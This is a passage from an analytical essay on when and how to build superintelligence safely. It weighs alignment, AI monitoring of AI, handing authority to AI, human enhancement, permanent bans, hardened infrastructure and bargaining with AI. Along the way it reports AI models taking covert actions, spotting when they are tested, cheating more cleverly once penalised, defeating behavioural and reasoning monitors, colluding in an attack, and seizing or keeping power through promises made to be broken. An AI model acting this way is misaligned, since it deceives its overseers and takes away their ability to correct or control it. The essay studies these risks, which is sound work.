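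This answers the objection well for the 97% figure, but the objection also applies to the later models, in which launching is often the best choice even at a risk of 20% or more. Few people would accept the certain death of a fifth of humanity in exchange for longer lives for the rest. A defender could reply that people are right to treat a shared risk differently from a sacrifice. But the models don't supply that moral judgement, and people could also judge that some risks to the whole species are unacceptable.

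Other critics questioned which outcomes the models include. The worst outcome in the models is death, but a superintelligence, or a few people who controlled one, might keep others alive in misery. The benefits might also go to a minority. If success gave 1,400 years to one person in ten and changed nothing for the rest, the threshold in the first model would fall from 97% to 77% (author's arithmetic).

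Several readers wanted more attention to other ways of living longer. Bostrom tests what would happen if medicine greatly reduced deaths before the launch, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. He agreed that advances in longevity research or in preserving people after death would justify longer waits, though he expects both to be hard to make widely available. Anyone who thinks such advances are likely within a few decades should favour a longer delay than most of his tables give.

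### Whether the wait would ever end

One commenter objected that people who rerun the model every year may never launch. Suppose it gives a wait of three years. A year later, the people then alive will again have about 40 years left on average, so the commenter expected the answer to be three years again.

In the basic model this doesn't happen as long as the risk really falls. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches a fixed level, for example 19% if it falls by 10% a year. Starting from 50%, the wait is 9.4 years. After one year the risk is 45% and the remaining wait is 8.4 years, as planned (author's arithmetic).

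The objection is correct if safety research keeps disappointing people. If they expected the risk to fall by 10% every year but it stayed at 50%, they would calculate a wait of 9.4 years each time. They could avoid this by revising their estimate of r when progress failed to appear. At r = 0, however, the best choice under the basic model is to launch at once with a 50% risk, which is an odd result when safety research has failed. The simpler rule leads to the same choice for humanity as a whole, because if the launch never gets safer, waiting only adds to the chance that something else destroys humanity first. But that rule counts only whether a launch eventually succeeds, and ignores the centuries people might live in the meantime.

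Bostrom describes two ways a delay could become permanent. People may put off a frightening step each time it comes close. Each new group of leaders might also be healthy and not very old, and so have its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent a permanent delay, unless a single power or an international body controlled the timing.

### Where the progress comes from

All these calculations assume that the risk falls as time passes, but it falls only if researchers make discoveries and developers use them. Three years of waiting would cut a 50% risk to 27% if r were 20% a year, but would leave it at 50% if nobody learned anything. The risk could even rise if a halt moved the work to less careful developers, or let unused chips accumulate and later allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Bostrom lists both among many ways a badly managed pause could backfire.

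Nobody has measured r for a superintelligence, and the recommended wait depends heavily on it. The pauses of 2026 gave little evidence about how quickly researchers can learn to align a much more capable system. A planner who didn't know whether r was 1% or 20% couldn't tell from these models whether launching immediately or waiting seven years would be better for people now alive. For humanity as a whole, both values favour waiting at least two decades when the risk is 50%.

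## What could turn a delay into lasting safety

The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers believe that people can't prevent it forever but can slow it down until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). For the safety to last, the risk would have to keep falling after the delay ended. By then people might know how to align a superintelligence, have an aligned AI to protect them, or be much more intelligent themselves. Otherwise they would need a permanent ban, defences that hold against any attack, or a bargain the AI has reason to keep.

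### Aligning superintelligence

An aligned superintelligence would not try to seize power, so people's safety would no longer depend on their ability to contain it. To reduce the risk permanently, the alignment method would have to work on systems far more capable than any researchers had tested, and on the successors those systems designed. Every developer would also have to use the method, unless the aligned systems could stop those who didn't.

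Research has produced some measurable gains. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained models to reason about rules against covert actions before doing a task. After this training, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 0.4% of tests, down from 13%. The models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the drop. The same year, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective, and three of the four teams asked to identify it succeeded. The team that failed could question the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data.

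The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano calls the available fixes promising but partial, and none is reliable yet. His main job is leading work on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. Rodriguez concludes from the tests of OpenAI's Astra described earlier that the two main ways of checking a model, watching its behaviour and reading its reasoning, have both started to fail.

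AI systems might help speed up alignment research. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark measures their judgment about which safety research is worth doing. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that once testers remove a shortcut, newer models score worse than older ones, and some score worse than chance. He adds that the models' answers may simply reflect a different view of how to do research from the benchmark's, so the scores are weak evidence of a decline. Amodei, whom Zvi quotes, thinks AI is incredibly valuable for alignment research but warns that people may not be able to trust its work.

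Researchers are getting better at correcting the faults they can measure, but more capable models are making those measurements less reliable, so this progress is not good evidence that research is getting closer to solving the problem.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. One of their reasons is that AI doesn't stop at human level. In the board game Go, AI took a year to progress from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If general ability rose as fast, researchers would have about a year to study systems roughly as capable as people.

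Those who expect alignment to succeed can reply that a slowdown would stretch out that year, and that each generation of trusted systems could help to check the next. Success would be easier to recognise if researchers correctly predicted, several generations in a row, how a stronger model would behave when it couldn't tell it was being tested. Someone would also have to watch for problems, and Zvi reports that Christiano thinks companies' risk assessment is probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

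### Staying ahead of misaligned systems

Not every AI would have to be aligned if the aligned ones stayed stronger. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using AI to monitor and control other AI, so that aligned systems stay ahead and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. By Zvi's account, Barak says this will fail on the current path. It would require a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

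The faster capability grows, the further careful developers fall behind while they check their models. Suppose they spend three months checking each model, while a careless rival releases equally capable models without waiting. If capability doubles every year, the rival's latest model is 1.2 times as capable as the newest checked one. If it doubles every three months, the rival's model is twice as capable (author's arithmetic). To keep up, the careful developers would need either faster checks or a large head start.

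The trusted systems would also have to keep their lead forever, so this only postpones the danger unless they gain a way to stop the others permanently.

### Handing protection to an aligned AI

People could give an aligned AI the authority to prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. In *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander defends ideas of this kind. He distinguishes *successionism*, the view that AIs should replace people as rulers even at people's expense, from *handoverism*, the view that people should put their own interests first but aligned AIs in control might serve them well.

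His argument begins with human tyrants. Today a president who wanted to become a dictator would need workers and soldiers, who might refuse. If AI replaced both, whoever commanded the military AIs could seize power. If several officials had to approve each order, they could still seize power together. Defenders of freedom would have to stop every attempt, because a dictator would need only one to succeed.

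Alexander's most limited proposal is to make military AIs loyal to democracy rather than to any person or group. He admits that this is already a form of handover. In stronger versions, an AI could stand for president, or each citizen could have an AI that negotiated and voted for them, with a right to override it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, understands him to favour the strongest version, in which people who are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned let it arrange the world as it sees fit.

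The idea became a public dispute in October 2026, when Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard attacking what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his view that insiders believe this because they think the replacement is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

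Ball's essay version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, gives his personal views on how a handover could happen without anyone choosing it. If a company's AI could do almost everything and human managers only slowed it down, the company's owners would have a strong incentive to stop managing it. Competition could then push other companies to do the same.

In November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei believe people will and should hand over authority to AI safely. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* relays that report and the company's denial. In a reply that Zvi quotes, Amodei called government by AI a terrible idea. He argued that people should reject it for the same reason they should reject autocracy, because efficiency doesn't justify giving up legitimacy and self-determination. He distinguished it from letting AI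 design a drug or write a program, which he often favours.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replies that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. He cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang has also rejected a handover, although he thinks avoiding one will probably require the whole industry to change course. Zvi thinks most AI companies know that handover is a poor solution but have no better one. He considers not building superintelligence the only less doomed alternative.

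A person might accept the risk of handing control to AIs because keeping humans in control is also risky. Suppose a handover has a 20% chance of going wrong and otherwise ends the danger, while human control carries a 1% risk of disaster each year. The accumulated risk of human control passes 20% after 22 years and reaches 63% after a century. If ten more years of research halved the risk of a handover, waiting would raise the overall chance of success only from 80% to 81% (author's arithmetic). A commenter on *Types of handoff to AIs* thinks it may well be a good idea to trust AIs even while there is a serious chance they are scheming.

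But nobody knows how to estimate the 20%. Teslo asks how people could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and how most of humanity would consent to its rule. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger writing for the research group Forethought, wants to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their values as they reflect on moral arguments. This might keep today's moral mistakes from becoming permanent, but people could learn little about an AI's later values by testing its present ones.

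Success is also hard to define, since Christiano's definition counts even a benign handover as a takeover if people can't reverse it. A right to revoke the AI's authority would solve this only if people remained able to use it. A comment on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that people can judge difficult work because they have done similar work themselves. If they only review an AI's decisions, they gradually lose this skill without noticing. A president who made every decision but relied on an AI's briefings might already have handed over more control than it appeared.

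### Making people more intelligent

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, but they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports their suggestion that a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses could help the planet through the transition. Greater human intelligence would lower the hazard only by helping people solve alignment or recognise that they hadn't solved it.

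Choosing among embryos would probably not be enough to produce supergeniuses. Suppose the genetic part of IQ varies among siblings with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. With a perfect genetic test, the best of ten embryos would on average be about 11.5 points above the mean. If the test's predictions correlated at only 0.3 with the true genetic differences, the gain would be about 3.5 points (author's arithmetic). Producing supergeniuses would take a stronger method, such as editing many genes at once, which nobody has shown to be safe.

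An advantage of this route is that people could measure whether it worked by checking whether the researchers it produced solved problems that others had failed to solve. The main difficulty is that the first enhanced researchers would need more than twenty years to grow up and learn the field.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait. Zvi notes that Elon Musk expects people to be "like pet Labradors" beside a superintelligence, but has backed technology that connects brains to computers to help people keep an advantage. Such a device might make a researcher more productive, but it wouldn't make neurons much faster, so any further improvement would have to come mostly from the machine.

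Enhanced people might also use their talents to build AI sooner, since intelligence doesn't guarantee caution. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would forbid this, but inspectors would have to catch rule-breakers much cleverer than today's.

### Preventing superintelligence for ever

Most supporters of a ban want it to end when researchers know how to build a superintelligence safely. If researchers never learn how, the ban would have to be permanent. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) considers what that might require. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear weapon by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass.

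In such a world, a few destructive people would be enough to cause a disaster. Bostrom thinks civilisation could survive only with much better preventive policing and global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour so they can intervene.

If better methods eventually let people train a superintelligence on ordinary computers, enforcing a permanent ban would require surveillance more like what Bostrom describes than like data-centre inspections. A government with that power could find every opponent before they organised. A worldwide government would also have no foreign rivals to weaken it or shelter those who fled, so its tyranny might last as long as the ban.

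Bostrom recognises this danger and doesn't argue that governments should build the system he describes. A supporter could reply that extinction is worse than tyranny, and that citizens could record and inspect the officers too. That reply is reasonable as long as the officers obey the law. If they stopped, they could use the tags to monitor the people who were supposed to correct them.

People also couldn't be confident that the ban would keep working. After 50 years without a breach, they could be 95% confident only that the risk of a breach had been below about 6% a year. At 6% a year, the chance of remaining safe would halve about every 12 years. Showing with the same confidence that the risk was below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a breach (author's arithmetic). Inspectors could learn more from minor violations, but only if they detected them.

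### Hardening society

A hostile AI's attacks on a hardened society would fail, no matter who had built the AI. The RAND paper on protecting infrastructure hypothesizes that practical safeguards could work however intelligent the attacker was. It suggests isolating systems from networks, limiting bandwidth, using encryption and requiring several people to act together.

Some of these defences don't depend on being cleverer than the attacker. A random 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, and intelligence doesn't help to guess it. But an attacker could target the person who holds the key or the program that uses it. Human attackers have also already beaten isolation. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges even though the machines controlling them weren't connected to the internet.

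In October 2026, frontier AI systems found critical flaws in the core infrastructure of the internet, and engineers hurried to repair them. OpenAI published Ball's remark that some people were calling the month "Black October". The same month, a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson. AI can therefore help both defenders and attackers. Defenders get a head start when a company shares a new model with them before its release, but they must install each repair everywhere, because an attacker can use any place they missed. Zvi also noted in November that hurried repairs had crashed some systems.

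Lasting protection is difficult when there are many targets. Suppose a superintelligence could win by breaking into any one of 10,000 critical systems, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. At least one would almost certainly fail in the first year. Reducing the total risk to 0.1% a year would require cutting each system's annual risk to one in ten million (author's arithmetic). Separating the systems so that no single breach was fatal would help far more than repairing them one by one.

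Hardening software could keep out even a superintelligence, because a given program has a limited number of flaws and AI could help people remove all of them before the program went into use. If programmers also proved that the program met its specification, it would stay secure against the attacks that the specification covered. Secure software wouldn't protect people from a new kind of weapon, or from someone giving the superintelligence access. People could test the defences by attacking them with the strongest available AI, but a superintelligence would be stronger than any AI used in the tests.

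In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, rather than try to build it first or slow its development. Their strategy draws on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to race or to attack first. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter fast-changing military AI.

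The Rideout strategy addresses conflict between rival states, not a misaligned superintelligence. States can be deterred because they have cities and leaders to lose, whereas an AI with copies in many countries may have nothing comparable. Rideout could still help indirectly, because governments that don't fear sudden defeat would find it easier to agree on a slowdown.

### Bargaining with AI systems

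Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggest making peace with a misaligned AI, whereas all the routes so far assume that people must control, prevent or defeat it. They argue in "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024) that current law pushes both sides towards conflict. An AI owns nothing, and its owners can switch it off whenever they like. If its aims differ from theirs, each side may do best by disabling the other first.

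One proposal would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then pursue its own aims by trading with people, and it would lose all future trade if it went to war with them. This could work with a misaligned AI, as long as people could offer something it wanted.

Suppose the AI has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the world's resources. Fighting would get it 40% of the current total on average, so it should prefer any peaceful deal that gives it more. If its chance of winning rises to 95% and the war would destroy only 5%, fighting would get it about 90%, and people couldn't safely keep more than a tenth (author's arithmetic).

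People might still be well off with only a tenth of the economy, since a tenth of an economy twenty times as large would be twice what they have today. But once the AI could take that tenth with almost no effort or risk, only its own aims would stop it. People would have bargaining power mainly while AIs still needed their labour.

Supporters can answer that there might be many AIs, each relying on the same courts and property law. If one robbed people, the others might punish it to protect their own property, much as Hanson expects shared institutions to keep the peace. This would fail if the AIs joined forces, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. But those agents were running inside the same test, and independent AIs with their own property might have less in common.

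Giving AIs legal rights could also lead to a peaceful loss of human control. Ball worries that markets may come to serve machines' demands as much as people's, or more. An AI able to own companies and work without pause might legally buy most of what matters. People could hardly tell whether the bargain would hold, because an AI that planned to break its promises would keep them until it stood to gain by breaking them.

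### Fitting a route into the time available

The times in the table are the author's rough judgments. Nobody has measured them.

| Route | Time needed | What it depends on | Does it survive a single failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning superintelligence | Unknown, perhaps years or decades | A method that works beyond the systems researchers tested | Yes with weak systems, probably not with the first superintelligence |
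| Handing over protection | Alignment first, then time to transfer authority | Reliable evidence of alignment, and public consent | No, if the AI is misaligned and people can't remove it |
| Enhancing intelligence | About 25 to 30 years if it starts with embryos | Safe genetic methods, and a ban that holds meanwhile | Yes, because people can try again while the ban holds |
| Permanent prevention | Years to set up, then for ever | Every government, and surveillance that keeps pace with technology | Only if officials catch the breach before someone finishes a superintelligence |
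| Hardening society | Years or decades, then constant upkeep | Removing flaws faster than attackers find them | Yes, if separate systems keep the damage local |
| Bargaining | A few years, while AIs still need people | The AI gaining more from trade than from war | Yes if other AIs enforce the deal, no if the strongest breaks it |

Human enhancement is a promising route, but it may take too long. Suppose a government starts a programme in 2027 and has a safe method for producing much more intelligent children by 2030. The first are born in 2031. If a worldwide slowdown ends in 2040, as the AI Futures Project proposes, they are nine years old when someone builds a superintelligence. They would finish their scientific training at about 26, in 2057, which is 17 years after the slowdown ends.

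Extending the slowdown could help, but the longer it has to last, the more likely it is to break down. If a treaty had a 2% chance of collapsing each year from 2027, it would have a 77% chance of lasting until 2040 and a 55% chance of lasting until 2057.

Alignment research would still do some good if a delay ended too early. If the risk of a launch started at 50% in 2027 and research reduced it by 10% a year, it would be about 13% in 2040 (author's arithmetic). Enhancement wouldn't have reduced the risk by then, because the enhanced children would be nine and wouldn't yet have solved anything. A government could reasonably fund both, as long as it didn't base the length of its treaty on the research and then count on the children to finish that research.
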